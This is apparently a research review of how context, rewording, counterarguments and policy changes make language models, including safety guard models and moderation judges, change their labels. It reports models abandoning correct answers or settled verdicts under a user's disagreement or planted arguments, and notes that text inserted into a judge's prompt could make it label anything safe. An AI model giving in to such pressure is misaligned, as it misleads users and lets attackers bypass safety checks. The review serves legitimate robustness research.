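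The user's opinion raised Claude Sonnet 5's rate of changed verdicts by 92 points on the ten least settled accounts and by 17.5 points on the fully settled ones. The average increase over all 240 accounts was 25.5 points, of which the ten least settled contributed only about 4. In one settled case, the narrator had poured water on someone's open wound to clean it. Sonnet 5 called this acceptable all 21 times, then changed its verdict to "wrong" when the user disagreed.

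Some of these settled verdicts may have been less stable than they looked. A model that gives a verdict 90% of the time will still give it 21 times in a row in about one case in nine. A user's confident opinion is also a much stronger influence than random letters, and it can be a legitimate reason to reconsider. Even so, a company that sent only borderline items to human reviewers could miss a large share of the labels that context changes.

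Because the right answers to the arithmetic task were known, gains can be compared with losses. When given the same "fairly confident" opinion, Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed wrong answers 51 points more often than right ones, mostly after redoing the calculation. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed right answers 16.5 points more often than wrong ones, usually without showing new work.

### Words the model has already seen

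The margin describes how easily a label changes, but not why a piece of text shifts the probabilities. One possible cause is *contextual entrainment*, the tendency of language models to favour words that already appear in the context. In *Llama See, Llama Do*, Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) identified it in five models by comparing a word's raw score with and without the context.

Llama 3.1 8B, for instance, was asked to complete the sentence "Greece is located on the continent of". Adding "Japan is in Asia" in front made "Asia" more likely, and so did adding the single word "Asia". Even a random word such as "Promotion" became more likely after it had appeared once. Meaning still affected the size of the increase, and false statements had a larger effect than true ones. The words usually started with a probability between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000. The context could multiply that by 10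 to 100, but most of the words would still be unlikely answers.

The researchers traced the effect to a small share of the model's attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier words to later ones. For questions about capital cities, switching off 36 of Llama 3.1 8B's 1,024 heads moved the distracting word from about 38th place among the model's candidates to about 1,290th, on average, compared with about 1,757th without any context. This barely affected the model's other abilities, but each subject involved a different set of heads.

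A classifier's labels are words too, so entrainment could affect them directly. A retrieved passage about locks may well contain the word "safe". If that raised the score for "safe" by 0.5 more than the score for "unsafe", the post at 0.55 would flip. This is a guess, since Niu and colleagues tested factual questions, not safety labels. *Better and Worse with Scale* (Kukreja, Sah and colleagues, 2026) reports that entrainment also depends on the model's size, in opposite directions for meaningful and meaningless text.

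Entrainment can't explain most of the changes described so far. The pseudo-words changed answers even though they had almost nothing in common with the questions or answers, and so did the inserted spaces, which contained no words. In Temkit's experiment, a history of mostly "no" answers made models more likely to say "yes", which is the opposite of what entrainment would produce.

Wang and colleagues suggest a cause that doesn't require shared words. A model divides a fixed amount of attention among all the text it receives, so adding text leaves less for the item. That would weaken the model's original preference and mix in any preference created by the new text, much as the line for LLaVA-1.5 shows. The researchers don't consider this a full explanation. It explains a general shift across many items, but not why the same nonsense makes a model better at one exam question and worse at the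 next.

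## Do larger models change their labels less?

Larger models usually change their labels less than smaller ones in the same family, meaning models that one developer built in several sizes. The improvement often levels off, and even very large models change some labels. Size predicts little across families, which is one reason Wysa's ranking of six commercial models couldn't settle the question. Some kinds of added text affect large models more than small ones.

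Size here means the number of parameters, the values a model learns in training. Most experiments on models of known size reword the item or reorder its answer options instead of adding text around the item, so they give only indirect evidence about the effect of added context.

### Llama models from 8 to 405 billion parameters

Li (2025), in *Old Experience Helps*, borrowed three checks that survey researchers use to catch careless respondents. Li had three Llama 3.1 models, with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, classify the main contribution of each of 816 biomedical papers, based on its abstract, as an interesting hypothesis, a technical advance or a new finding. Li then asked again with the options attached to different letters, with the lettered options in a different order, and with a question about what was *not* the main contribution.

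The smallest model changed between 10.5% and 25.4% of its labels, depending on the check. The largest model, with fifty times as many parameters, changed fewer labels, but still more than 5% on average. Some of those changes may be noise, even though Li set the temperature to zero. The reversed question also tests whether a model can handle the word "not", so a small model may fail it even if its label for the paper is stable.

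Under most of the checks, models of all three sizes changed their labels most often for papers in the rarest category, the 62 that experts had called interesting hypotheses.

Li also used the models' labels to estimate whether technical advances receive fewer citations than new findings. With the smallest model's original labels, they received about 6% fewer, but reordering the options produced estimates from 28% fewer to 5% more. The largest model's estimate was steadier, starting at 17% fewer and staying between 10% and 24% fewer, but it still varied enough that the order of the options can't be ignored.

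### Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters

In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested six sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 model. They reworded questions from four benchmarks and compared each model's answer to the original wording with its most common result across the rewordings. Human annotators judged that 92% to 98% of the pairs of wordings they compared had exactly the same meaning.

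These are the results for GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, with the models' reasoning mode turned off.

| Parameters | Right on the original wording | Result changed | Right answers lost | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 62.7% | 17.7% | 16.0% | 20.6% |
| 1.7 billion | 83.1% | 11.4% | 7.9% | 28.7% |
| 4 billion | 90.8% | 5.7% | 3.2% | 30.3% |
| 8 billion | 93.2% | 4.8% | 3.5% | 23.1% |
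| 14 billion | 94.6% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 17.0% |
| 32 billion | 94.2% | 4.1% | 3.2% | 19.6% |

When the context changed, the model with 4 billion parameters lost one-fifth as large a share of its right answers as the smallest model did. The share hardly changed in larger models, and the remaining differences are small enough to be chance. The share of wrong answers that were corrected showed no such trend and was about the same in the largest model as in the smallest.

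On TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, the share of results that changed fell from 21.9% for the smallest model to 11.7% at 14 billion parameters, then rose slightly to 13.7% at 32 billion. On SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, the smallest model instead changed the fewest results, 9.1%, compared with 15% to 22% for the other five. This stability was not useful, however, because the smallest model got none of the questions right. It declined to answer about 90% of them in the original wording and even more when they were reworded.

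### Guard models and hate speech

In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) study a task closer to moderation. They reworded chatbots' replies and counted how often at least one rewording changed a guard model's label. They tested a small and a large version from each of three model families.

| Family | Small version | Large version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (1 and 8 billion parameters) | 50.9% | 44.5% |
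| Granite Guardian 3.1 (2 and 8 billion) | 28.4% | 27.9% |
| ShieldGemma (2 and 9 billion) | 35.0% | 29.8% |

The larger version's labels flipped less often in every family, but not by much. Each percentage in the table is the plain average of three groups' flip rates, not the share of all replies that flipped. Pinneri and Louizos grouped the replies by whether the guard model had first scored them as confidently unsafe, ambiguous or confidently safe. Fewer than 1% of the confidently safe replies flipped for any model, so the average mostly reflects the other two groups.

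Within the groups, the large version flipped its labels less often in six of nine comparisons. The clearest exception was Granite Guardian on confidently unsafe replies, where the large version flipped 60% of its labels and the small one 36%. Individual comparisons like this one could easily be chance, because some groups had rates of exactly 50%, 75% or 83.33% and so probably contained only a handful of replies. Training a guard model to be consistent made far more difference than size did, lowering the small Llama Guard's average flip rate from 50.9% to 18.2%.

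In a study of hate speech, larger models' labels weren't reliably more stable. In *Hatevolution*, Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues (2025) took 341 sentences from Reddit, replaced one word in each with a recently coined word of the same meaning, such as "doomscrolling", and asked 20 models whether each version was hateful. Three of the model families came in several sizes, but their largest models had only a few billion parameters.

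| Family | Small | Base | Large | XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN-Alpaca | not tested | 0.7% | 4.0% | 14.1% |
| FLAN-T5 | 0.0% | 11.2% | 16.0% | 14.0% |
| mT0 | 0.0% | 0.6% | 14.1% | 3.5% |

The researchers suggest that the larger models may flip more because they memorise more of their training text. Some of the results have a simpler explanation. The two models with no flips gave every sentence the same label. The increase from large to XL in FLAN-Alpaca also disappears if invalid answers count as changes. The large model flipped 4.0% of its labels, but for another 10.9% of sentences it stopped giving a valid answer when the new word appeared. Its total is therefore 14.9%, against 14.1% for the XL model, which always gave a valid answer. The remaining differences are weak evidence for any trend, and they don't show that the larger models were steadier.

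### Arguments for the wrong answer

Adding an argument is a much stronger test than changing a word. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) gave seven models multiple-choice exam questions. Whenever a model answered correctly, they showed it a short argument for a wrong option. Because they challenged only correct answers, a weak model's initial errors couldn't inflate its flip rate.

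Within the Qwen3.5 family, the 4-billion-parameter model changed 64.3% of its correct answers, the 9-billion model 39.3% and the 35-billion model 17.5%. This is the steepest effect of size in any of these studies, but it didn't extend to other families. Llama 3.3 70B is nearly eight times as large as the 9-billion Qwen model but changed almost twice the share of its correct answers (75.8%).

Each model had written the arguments against its own answers, so the larger models might have faced stronger or weaker arguments than the smaller ones. The researchers checked this by giving models arguments that other models had written. Differences between the models receiving the arguments explained 77% of the variation in flip rates, while differences between the models writing them explained 12%.

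The same family gave a different result on hate-speech labels. *Whitewashing Hate, Smearing Harmless Content* (2026) tested Qwen3.5 models with 2, 4 and 9 billion parameters and reports that the larger ones were more accurate than the smaller ones on the posts alone, but less accurate when the input also argued for the opposite label. A larger model is more likely to know the answer to an exam question, but labelling a borderline post takes judgement, and knowing more facts may not help a model stick to its judgement.

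### Why the kind of context matters

Kukreja and colleagues examined whether larger models are less influenced by added text in general, or only by text that there is reason to distrust. They measured contextual entrainment, the tendency to favour words that have already appeared, in seven Cerebras-GPT models with between 111 million and 13 billion parameters. They placed a sentence or a single word before a factual prompt such as "The capital of Germany is" and recorded how much the raw score of a wrong answer rose.

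| Text in front of the prompt | Rise with 111 million parameters | Rise with 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| False statement ("The capital of Germany is Munich.") | 9.69 | 2.30 |
| Related fact ("The Eiffel Tower is in Paris.") | 7.06 | 3.90 |
| Random word ("Calculator.") | 0.82 | 1.97 |

With scale, the pull of the false statement fell to about a quarter and the pull of the random word more than doubled. Both trends roughly follow a power law,

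E(N) = a × N^b,

where N is the number of parameters and E is the rise in raw score. The exponent b was −0.33 for false statements and +0.22 for random words, so a model ten times as large would have about 0.47 times the pull from a false statement and 1.65 times the pull from a random word. The researchers found the same pair of opposite trends in a second family, Pythia.

The researchers' explanation is that larger models are better both at copying patterns from their input and at rejecting content that conflicts with what they learned in training. A false claim about Germany triggers both abilities, and rejection has the stronger effect. The word "calculator" contains no claim to reject, so only copying applies. This is an interpretation of the scores, since the researchers didn't look for the two abilities inside the models.

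Retrieved passages are usually of the same kind as the related fact. Adding that fact raised the score of the wrong answer, "Paris", but in the largest model it raised the score of "Berlin" by nearly as much. The difference between the two increases fell from 5.71 in the smallest model to 0.55 in the largest.

This difference could determine whether a label changes. Suppose a guard model gives a message an 80% probability of being unsafe, and a stray word in a retrieved passage happens to be "safe". If that word raised the raw score of "safe" by 0.82, the probability of "unsafe" would drop to 64% and the label would stay the same. If it raised the score by 1.97, the probability would drop to 36% and the label would change. The larger model would then be less stable, provided both models started with the same margin.

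Nobody has measured entrainment on safety labels in this way, and there are two reasons to expect a weaker effect. First, a guard model's prompt normally contains both label words already, so another occurrence may add little. Second, Cerebras-GPT and Pythia lack the later training that teaches a chatbot to follow instructions.

Labelled examples are another kind of context that can change a large model's labels more than a small one's. According to *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026), a 2023 study found that only large models follow examples with swapped labels. If friendly reviews are marked "negative", a small model keeps using the word in its usual sense, while a large one adopts the new meaning. The same skill lets a model learn a moderation team's conventions from past decisions. It would make the larger model change more labels, and whether those changes are improvements depends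 on whether the examples are right.

By contrast, some added text hardly affects models of any size. *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) tests how robust models are to faults in written-out reasoning. When the fault was redundant steps, models of all sizes scored close to the maximum. For another kind of fault, the smallest models scored about 0.42 and those above 500 billion parameters scored 0.80 to 0.90. A random word can therefore shift a large model's scores more than a small model's, even though redundant text doesn't change the large model's final answer, because most answers have a wide enough margin that the shift doesn't change them.

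### What earlier studies found

Jang, Kwon and Lukasiewicz (2021), in *Accurate, yet inconsistent?*, found that larger language models are not always more consistent. They trained small and large versions of several models to judge how two sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other. They then swapped the order of the sentences. Each sentence carried a tag such as "Premise" or "Hypothesis", so the meaning stayed the same.

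On a task with 393,000 training examples, the larger version was more consistent in every model family. On a task with only 2,500, the larger version was less consistent in three of the four families. Consistency fell from 66.4% to 59.6% for RoBERTa, from 62.5% to 40.1% for GPT-2 and from 86.6% to 59.2% for Electra. The researchers suspect that a large model overfits when it has few examples, meaning that it learns details specific to those examples instead of the task. The exception, T5, had trained on all five of the study's tasks together, which fits their explanation.

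Part of the decline may instead have occurred because the small Electra model mostly repeated one label. It was right only 55.4% of the time on a question with two possible answers, so it had learned very little. On another small task, it called every pair of sentences equivalent, so it was 100% consistent.

Two years later, Weber and colleagues compared plain LLaMA models with Alpaca models, which are LLaMA models trained to follow instructions. Both came in four sizes from 7 to 65 billion parameters. The researchers set up the same task in 96 ways, with changes that included the wording of the instruction, the worked examples and the use of examples from another task. Across these setups, the larger Alpaca models were more consistent than the smaller ones, but the larger LLaMA models were not. In a preliminary test that varied only the wording of the instruction, consistency rose with size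 in both groups.

### What else differs between small and large models

A weak model may change more labels simply because it has more errors to correct. On maths, the smallest Qwen3 model changed 17.7% of its results and the largest 4.1%. If the largest had started with the smallest's accuracy but kept its own rates of losing correct answers and fixing wrong ones, it would have changed about 9.3%. If the smallest had started with the largest's accuracy and kept its own rates, it would have changed 16.3%. Starting accuracy therefore accounts for roughly one to five of the 14 points between them, depending on which model is adjusted, so most of the gap is a real difference in steadiness. By a similar calculation, starting accuracy accounts for about half of the gap between the least and most stable models in Wysa's test.

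Models of the same size can also differ in their training. Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B come from the same developer, but when Faghih and colleagues reworded SimpleQA questions, Llama 3 changed 15.7% of its results and Llama 3.1 only 2.6%. Llama 3.1 looked more stable because it declined to answer 96% of the questions. On a set of harder maths problems, it was less stable than Llama 3, changing 22.0% of its results compared with 12.1%.

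Models of similar size from different makers can differ just as much in how often they change their labels. In *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications*, Mistral 7B changed 15% to 38% of its labels, depending on the task, while Llama 3.1 8B changed 5% to 11%.

Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, tested ten models with 1 to 7.6 billion parameters and measured the gap between each model's best and worst accuracy under four versions of a prompt. The correlation between model size and this gap ranged from −0.24 to +0.47 over five benchmarks, and none of the correlations was statistically significant. With only ten models, a correlation had to be about 0.65 or more to reach significance, so the study could have missed a moderate effect. But larger models didn't tend to have smaller gaps in the three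 families that came in two sizes either. In 15 comparisons within these families, the larger model had the wider gap ten times and the narrower gap three times, with two ties. A model that is close to guessing under every prompt can also have a small gap even if its labels change, which makes the gap a weak measure of stability here.

Reasoning can matter as much as size. With reasoning turned on, the Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters changed 3.8% of its results on the school-level maths problems, close to the 4.1% that the 32-billion-parameter model changed without reasoning. On SimpleQA, however, reasoning raised the largest model's rate from 15.0% to 20.5%. If a small model answers at once and a large one reasons first, comparing them can't separate the effect of size from the effect of reasoning.

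Even the number of parameters can be a misleading measure of size. In the study of counterarguments, the Qwen3.5 model with 35 billion parameters was the best at keeping its correct answers, but it uses only about 3 billion of them for each token. By that count it is smaller than the model with 4 billion, which abandoned more than three times as many answers. Parameter counts for commercial models are often not public. OpenAI does publish the sizes of its two GPT-oss models, and the larger was steadier on both of She and colleagues' tasks, but two models are too few to establish a trend. Temkit's Claude and Gemini models can be ranked only by their product names.

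### A comparison that would isolate size

A fair test would compare models of at least four sizes from one family. The models should share an architecture, training data and later training, which a family name alone doesn't guarantee. Every model would label the same items under the same policy, with the same added text, and either without reasoning or with the same limit on reasoning length. Researchers would run each condition at least twice so that they could subtract run-to-run noise.

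The results should give separate rates for correct labels lost and wrong labels corrected. Researchers could also match starting accuracy by counting losses only on items that every model size labels correctly without the added text. These would tend to be easy items with wide margins, so the rates would understate how often labels change in practice, but the comparison between sizes would be fair. A test needs about 1,900 items that both models first label correctly to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference between a 6% loss and a 4% loss.

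Researchers would also have to repeat the test with different kinds of text. The larger models in a family could easily change their labels less in response to false claims but more in response to stray words, and an average over the two would hide both trends.

There seems to be no published comparison of flip rates by size for models released in the second half of 2026. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (2026) tests many recent models on a labelling task, deciding whether a person or an AI wrote a text. Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher than Sonnet 5.5, which scored higher than Haiku 5.5, but these scores measure how well the models label, not whether their labels change when the context does.

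Park and Lee's test of three OpenAI models comes closer to answering this question. GPT-6 Luna had the least stable labels of the three and was also weaker than GPT-6.1 Sol on the human-or-AI task. But much of Luna's instability was noise, and OpenAI hasn't said how large either model is.

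## When should context change a label, and can a label be too stable?

Whether a model should change its label depends on what the added text contributes. An encyclopaedia paragraph about door locks doesn't affect whether a request to break into a neighbour's house is harmful, so the label should stay the same.

Context should change a label when it reveals what the item means. *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context* (Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a post that reads "Keep the hell out". The post looks hostile on its own, but not as a reply to someone asking for the title of a film with "hell out" in its name.

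The right label can also change when the rules change. Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026) point out in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind AI Labels* that "you are awful at this" may break a gaming policy against insulting other players, but doesn't break a hate-speech policy that covers only attacks on protected groups.

High consistency is desirable only when the added text is irrelevant to the label. A label is too stable if it stays the same after an explanation or a new policy that should have changed it.

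### How often people change their labels

Comparing the labels people give with and without context gives a rough idea of how many labels a conversation should change. Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020), in *Toxicity Detection*, had two separate groups label the same Wikipedia comments, and showed only one group the previous comment and the discussion's title. Xenos and colleagues showed raters news comments with the comment each one replied to, and compared their labels with those of earlier raters who had seen the comments alone. Menini and colleagues, in *Abuse is Contextual, What about NLP?* (2021), had one group label tweets twice, three months apart, once with the preceding tweets and once without them.

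| Study | Items | Labels that differed | Main direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pavlopoulos and colleagues | 250 Wikipedia comments | 5.2% | To "toxic" (9 of 13) |
| Xenos and colleagues | 10,000 news comments | 5.3% | To "not toxic" |
| *Abuse is Contextual, What about NLP?* | More than 8,000 tweets | 12% | To "not toxic" (81%) |

Not all of these changes were due to the context. For *Revisiting Contextual Toxicity Detection in Conversations* (Anuchitanukul, Ive and Specia, 2021), one of the three researchers reviewed all 1,070 tweets whose label had changed. The reviewer judged that the context was needed in 55% of cases, the first label was a mistake in 21%, the earlier tweets may have misled the raters in 10%, and the remaining 14% were unclear with or without context. By this one person's judgment, the conversation gave a good reason to change the label of about 6.6% of all the tweets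 in the study.

These percentages look small partly because most comments are harmless. Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, reexamined the news comments that Xenos and colleagues had used. The original raters had called 7.2% of them toxic, while raters who saw the conversation called only 1.2% toxic, so at least five in six of the original "toxic" labels disappeared. The second group came from a different platform and had passed a quality screen, so the conversation may not account for the whole drop.

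Language models don't necessarily use a conversation as people do. Yue and Vance had Claude Haiku 5.5 label 1.25 million news comments and found that it often treated the word "you" as a sign of toxicity. Among comments that the crowd considered harmless, it flagged 12% of those that never used "you" to address someone and 51% of those that did so four or more times. It also flagged too many replies deep in a thread, where people say "you" more often. Showing Haiku the previous comment made this error slightly worse, even though that comment shows that "you" is just the person the writer is answering.

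Seeing the earlier comment also had opposite effects on people's and models' labels. When people saw only the replies, replies to toxic comments were 2.48 times as likely to be rated toxic as replies to harmless ones. When they saw both comments, this ratio rose to 3.36. For every language model in the study, seeing both comments lowered the ratio.

### Understanding an item and applying a policy

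*Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of whether models change their labels when they should. It covers 13 judge models, ten general and three specialised for safety.

They divide labelling into two steps. The judge first works out what the item is about, which means its category of harm, if any, and how severe it is. The judge then applies the policy, which turns the category and severity into "safe" or "unsafe". A remark that women have historically faced discrimination, for example, belongs to the category "violence and hate". It is low in severity because it is neutral information, so the study's standard policy makes it safe. If h is the first step and g the second, judge f's label for item x under policy s is

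f(x | s) = g(h(x), s).

An explanation of the item should affect only h, and a new policy should affect only g. The researchers define a measure for each. With N items, an explanation c_i for each item x_i, and a changed policy s′,

context-sensitivity = (1/N) Σ 1{f(x_i with c_i | s) ≠ f(x_i | s)}

steerability = (1/N) Σ 1{f(x_i | s′) ≠ f(x_i | s)}.

The term 1{…} equals 1 if the two labels differ and 0 if they are the same.

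Context-sensitivity is the same measure as the flip rate, so it can't separate good changes from bad ones. Suppose a judge mislabels 30 of 100 requests because they contain unfamiliar slang. If it used the explanations perfectly, it would change only those 30 labels, for a context-sensitivity of 30%. A judge that changed 30 labels at random would get the same score. The researchers therefore also report accuracy and F1, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms.

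### Explanations of new words

To test context-sensitivity, the researchers commissioned 194 requests in English that use slang or mention events from after July 2024, around when many of the judges' training data ended. The requests were meant to be impossible to judge without an explanation. In one, a basketball player's name is slang for a sexual act, which turns an innocent-sounding question about paying a neighbour's child into one about abuse. About 38% of the judges' labels for this request changed when context was added. Some of the labels that didn't change may already have been "unsafe".

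Explanations raised F1 by 0.06 on average, or about 10%. The open model gpt-oss-20b gained 0.09, while Qwen3 did slightly worse. The average figures imply that F1 rose from only about 0.60 to 0.66, which is low for judges that now had the missing information. Some judges may have ignored the explanation, and others may have used it but drawn the line between safe and unsafe in a different place from the human annotators.

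A second set had 779 requests in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, about half of which depended on regional knowledge. Explanations brought no consistent benefit, probably because the judges could already interpret most of the expressions. Explanations also changed about half as many labels as they did on the new slang. In both sets, labels changed more often when a request contained words that are rare on the web. The researchers interpret this to mean that a judge with little prior knowledge of an item is more likely to change its label. A good judge should behave this way, but word frequency is a crude measure of knowledge because a common word can acquire a new meaning.

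### Why irrelevant explanations looked harmless

Alloula and colleagues also gave the judges explanations that belonged to other requests. F1 hardly changed, and they conclude that judges are robust to irrelevant context. This seems to contradict the finding by She and colleagues that Wikipedia passages flipped up to 24% of a guard model's labels for harmful requests.

Much of the disagreement comes from the measure, since F1, like accuracy, can stay the same while individual labels change. Irrelevant explanations did change some labels, and the researchers ranked the judges by how often this happened. The ranking was similar for relevant explanations, and NVIDIA's Nemotron Safety Guard changed the most labels in every experiment. Part of what the study calls sensitivity may therefore be ordinary instability.

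The effect of a shift in labels also depends on the mix of safe and harmful items. The shift towards "safe" made the guard models miss more of She and colleagues' harmful requests. But 133 of the 194 slang requests were safe, so on most of them the same shift would remove false alarms.

The irrelevant explanations were also much shorter (at most a few sentences, compared with five encyclopaedia passages) and came after the conversation instead of inside the user's message. Most of the models differed as well, but both studies tested Llama Guard 4 and gpt-oss-20b, so the choice of models can't be the whole explanation.

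### When the policy changes

The judges were much worse at following a new policy than at using an explanation. Removing the standard policy from the prompt changed their accuracy by no more than about 0.02, which suggests they relied mostly on what they learned in training.

The researchers then wrote two altered policies. Under the mixed policy, all content about self-harm counted as safe and all sexual content as unsafe. Under the strict policy, any mention of a harmful topic counted as unsafe, even a question about where to find help. On the multilingual requests, the judges changed about 5% of their labels on average, although a judge following the new policies would have changed more than 15%.

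Renaming the labels helped. When the judges sorted the same requests into classes 1 and 2, with the same definitions but no mention of safety, they changed more than twice as many labels. They could evidently apply the definitions, but the words "safe" and "unsafe" seem to have made them rely more on what they had learned in training.

But more changes did not always mean more correct labels. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on safe and unsafe items, so guessing scores 50%.

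| Items | Altered policy | Labels "safe" and "unsafe" | Labels 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual requests | Mixed | 57.5% | 68.1% |
| Multilingual requests | Strict | 54.1% | 55.9% |
| Replies to multilingual requests | Mixed | 68.9% | 69.3% |
| Replies to multilingual requests | Strict | 68.4% | 49.4% |
| Requests with new slang | Mixed | 62.5% | 64.3% |
| Requests with new slang | Strict | 63.4% | 62.9% |
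| Replies to requests with new slang | Mixed | 66.8% | 69.0% |
| Replies to requests with new slang | Strict | 62.1% | 69.4% |

Renaming improved accuracy in six of the eight comparisons, sometimes by very little. For replies to multilingual requests under the strict policy, it lowered accuracy by 19 points, to the level of guessing. A company that adopted renaming without testing it on its own policy could make its labels less accurate.

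The judges could follow even an absurd policy if it didn't conflict with their training. When told that only mentions of ball sports were unsafe, most labelled more than 95% of a set of harmless texts correctly. Harmful requests count as safe under this policy, but the Claude models and Cohere's Tiny Aya mislabelled between 15% and 45% of them.

A newsroom may need a judge that accepts descriptions of violence, and a judge that keeps applying its own standards is no use there. But resistance to instructions is sometimes useful. If a judge will label anything safe when instructed to, an attacker who can insert text into its prompt can bypass it. Alloula and colleagues acknowledge that a more adaptable judge is also more vulnerable to wrong or irrelevant information.

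Neither context-sensitivity nor steerability correlated with accuracy or with each other. With 13 judges, a correlation has to be about 0.55 to reach statistical significance, so the study could have missed a moderate link. Judges that were more steerable under one altered policy tended to be more steerable under the other, with correlations of 0.55 to 0.65. GPT-5.2 was among the most steerable judges and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the least, although OpenAI and Anthropic have since replaced both models.

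### Can a better prompt correct a wrong label?

A company that notices its model making mistakes will usually try to explain the task better. Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, measured how often this works. Nine models labelled 1,000 posts from each of five toxicity datasets, first with only the name of the concept, such as "toxic", and then with fuller prompts that added a definition, labelled examples or both. The *rescue rate* is the share of initial errors that a fuller prompt corrected:

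rescue rate = P(right with the fuller prompt | wrong at first).

Prompts corrected 34.8% of errors overall. Errors were hardest to correct when the model's confidence was high. Prompts corrected 51.8% of errors made with 60% to 70% confidence, but only 20.8% of those made with confidence above 90%. Larger models were not easier to correct. Mistral Small, with 24 billion parameters, had the highest correction rate at 44.2%, and the rate for Llama 3.1 70B (31.3%) was lower than for Llama 3.1 8B (37.5%).

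A fuller prompt can also make correct labels wrong. Adding each dataset's definition changed 11.3% of labels but raised average accuracy only from 80.3% to 82.0%. Since there were two possible labels, the definition corrected about 6.5 labels per 100 posts and made about 4.8 wrong.

Some of the surviving errors may come from wrong human labels. A model counts as wrong whenever it disagrees with the human label, and human labels for toxicity are unstable. If the raters mislabelled a post, a model that disagrees with them is right to keep its answer. In the same analysis on a dataset designed to reduce one known bias in such labels, no model corrected even half of its errors. Biased labels are therefore unlikely to explain all of the surviving errors, but this result doesn't rule out other labelling mistakes.

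The researchers also swapped in definitions from other datasets, and the models followed them to a considerable extent. A narrow definition of hate speech made the models flag too few posts, and a broad definition of gaming toxicity made them flag too many. The swapped definitions changed 9% to 23% of labels.

This looks like the opposite of what Alloula and colleagues found, but the borrowed definitions were all familiar versions of one idea, whereas a policy that makes all self-harm content safe contradicts what developers train models to do. Also, no one calculated how many labels each borrowed definition should have changed, so a change of 23% could still be too small. The models' average confidence stayed between 85% and 91% whichever definition they used, so a company couldn't use the confidence scores to detect that it had pasted the wrong policy into its prompt.

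### A fuller policy for Bluesky

Moderation policies run to thousands of words, so a developer has to decide how much to put in the prompt. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) compares policy versions of different lengths on posts from the social network Bluesky. The shortest was a 242-word list of labels and their meanings. The longest, at about 3,000 words, added the reasons behind the policy and detailed rules with exceptions.

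On 1,000 random posts, detailed rules roughly halved the number that models flagged and raised F1 by up to 25%. But the two open models that the researchers followed most closely gave 95% and 96% of posts the same label, flagged or not flagged, at every level of detail in the rules.

Both results can hold because harmful posts are rare. Human annotators found only 27 harmful posts among the 1,000, so if even 4% or 5% of posts change status, they outnumber the harmful ones. With the full policy, Gemini 3.5 reached an F1 of 0.60, compared with 0.22 for Bluesky's own moderation system.

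The researchers also tried replacing the rules with past moderation decisions. For Gemini, ten typical examples of each kind of violation worked about as well as the full policy (0.59). When software instead looked up the past violations most similar to each new post, the models flagged too many posts and F1 fell sharply, so retrieved text can be very similar to an item and still be a poor guide to its label. This probably happened because a harmless post appeared alongside harmful posts that resembled it, while the few harmless examples came from unrelated official accounts.

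Specialised safety models did worse than general ones. Llama Guard 4 had an F1 of 0.14 with its built-in policy and 0.24 with Bluesky's, while the general model that Meta adapted to make it reached 0.44. The researchers conclude that safety models trained on a fixed policy are hard to steer. But Llama Guard did respond to Bluesky's policy, flagging 7.5% of posts instead of 11.5% and getting a higher F1, so it may be bad at moderating social media more than it is hard to steer. Shieldstral, which its developers trained to accept any policy, flagged 34% of the random posts and had an F1 of 0.13.

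### Pairs that need different labels

Pairs of nearly identical items with different correct labels can reveal that a classifier is too stable, which a flip rate can't. Yadav and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?*, wrote 163 such pairs in Hinglish, a mix of Hindi and English, to test misogyny classifiers. In one pair, the first sentence reports that someone called a woman a slur, and the second states that calling a woman that slur is wrong. A filter that looks only for the slur gives both sentences the same label.

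Yadav and Bhardwaj score classifiers by *pair consistency*, the share of pairs in which both labels are correct. Despite the measure's name, a classifier that always gives both sentences in a pair the same label scores zero. It labels one sentence in each pair correctly, so its accuracy is 50%.

On the 72 pairs that contain a slur, the best of five simple trained classifiers had an accuracy of 93% and a pair consistency of 82%. These must be different kinds of average, because 93% accuracy on 144 sentences leaves about ten errors, which could affect at most 14% of the pairs. The gap is still informative, since a moderator who removes both an insult and the reply condemning it has failed at the task, even though one of the two decisions was right.

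A leading language model labelled every pair correctly, but it had helped create the test and had information about its design, so its perfect score is weak evidence of how it would do on unfamiliar posts. Some of the pairs are also debatable. A sentence reporting that someone called a woman a slur counts as misogynistic in this test, although the woman's friend could have written it. The model marked sentences as borderline when they reported a slur without condemning it.

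### Is consistency almost correctness?

If correct answers tend to be stable and wrong ones tend to vary, developers could find errors without knowing the right labels. *Internal Consistency and Self-Feedback in Large Language Models* (Liang, Song and colleagues, 2024) proposes a similar hypothesis, called "Consistency Is (Almost) Correctness". Consistency here means agreement among repeated samples from one model, and the paper leaves aside conflicts between a model's knowledge and its context. A well-known technique uses the same idea by having the model solve a problem several times and taking the most common answer.

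This works well for problems with many possible wrong answers, because two mistaken attempts seldom arrive at the same one. Suppose each attempt is right with probability p, and the k possible wrong answers are equally likely. If two independent attempts agree, the probability that they are right is

p² / (p² + (1 − p)² / k).

If a single attempt has a probability p = 0.6 of being right and there are 100 possible wrong answers, an answer that two attempts agree on is 99.6% likely to be right. With only one possible wrong answer, as for a "safe" or "unsafe" label, it is 69% likely to be right, not much better than a single attempt.

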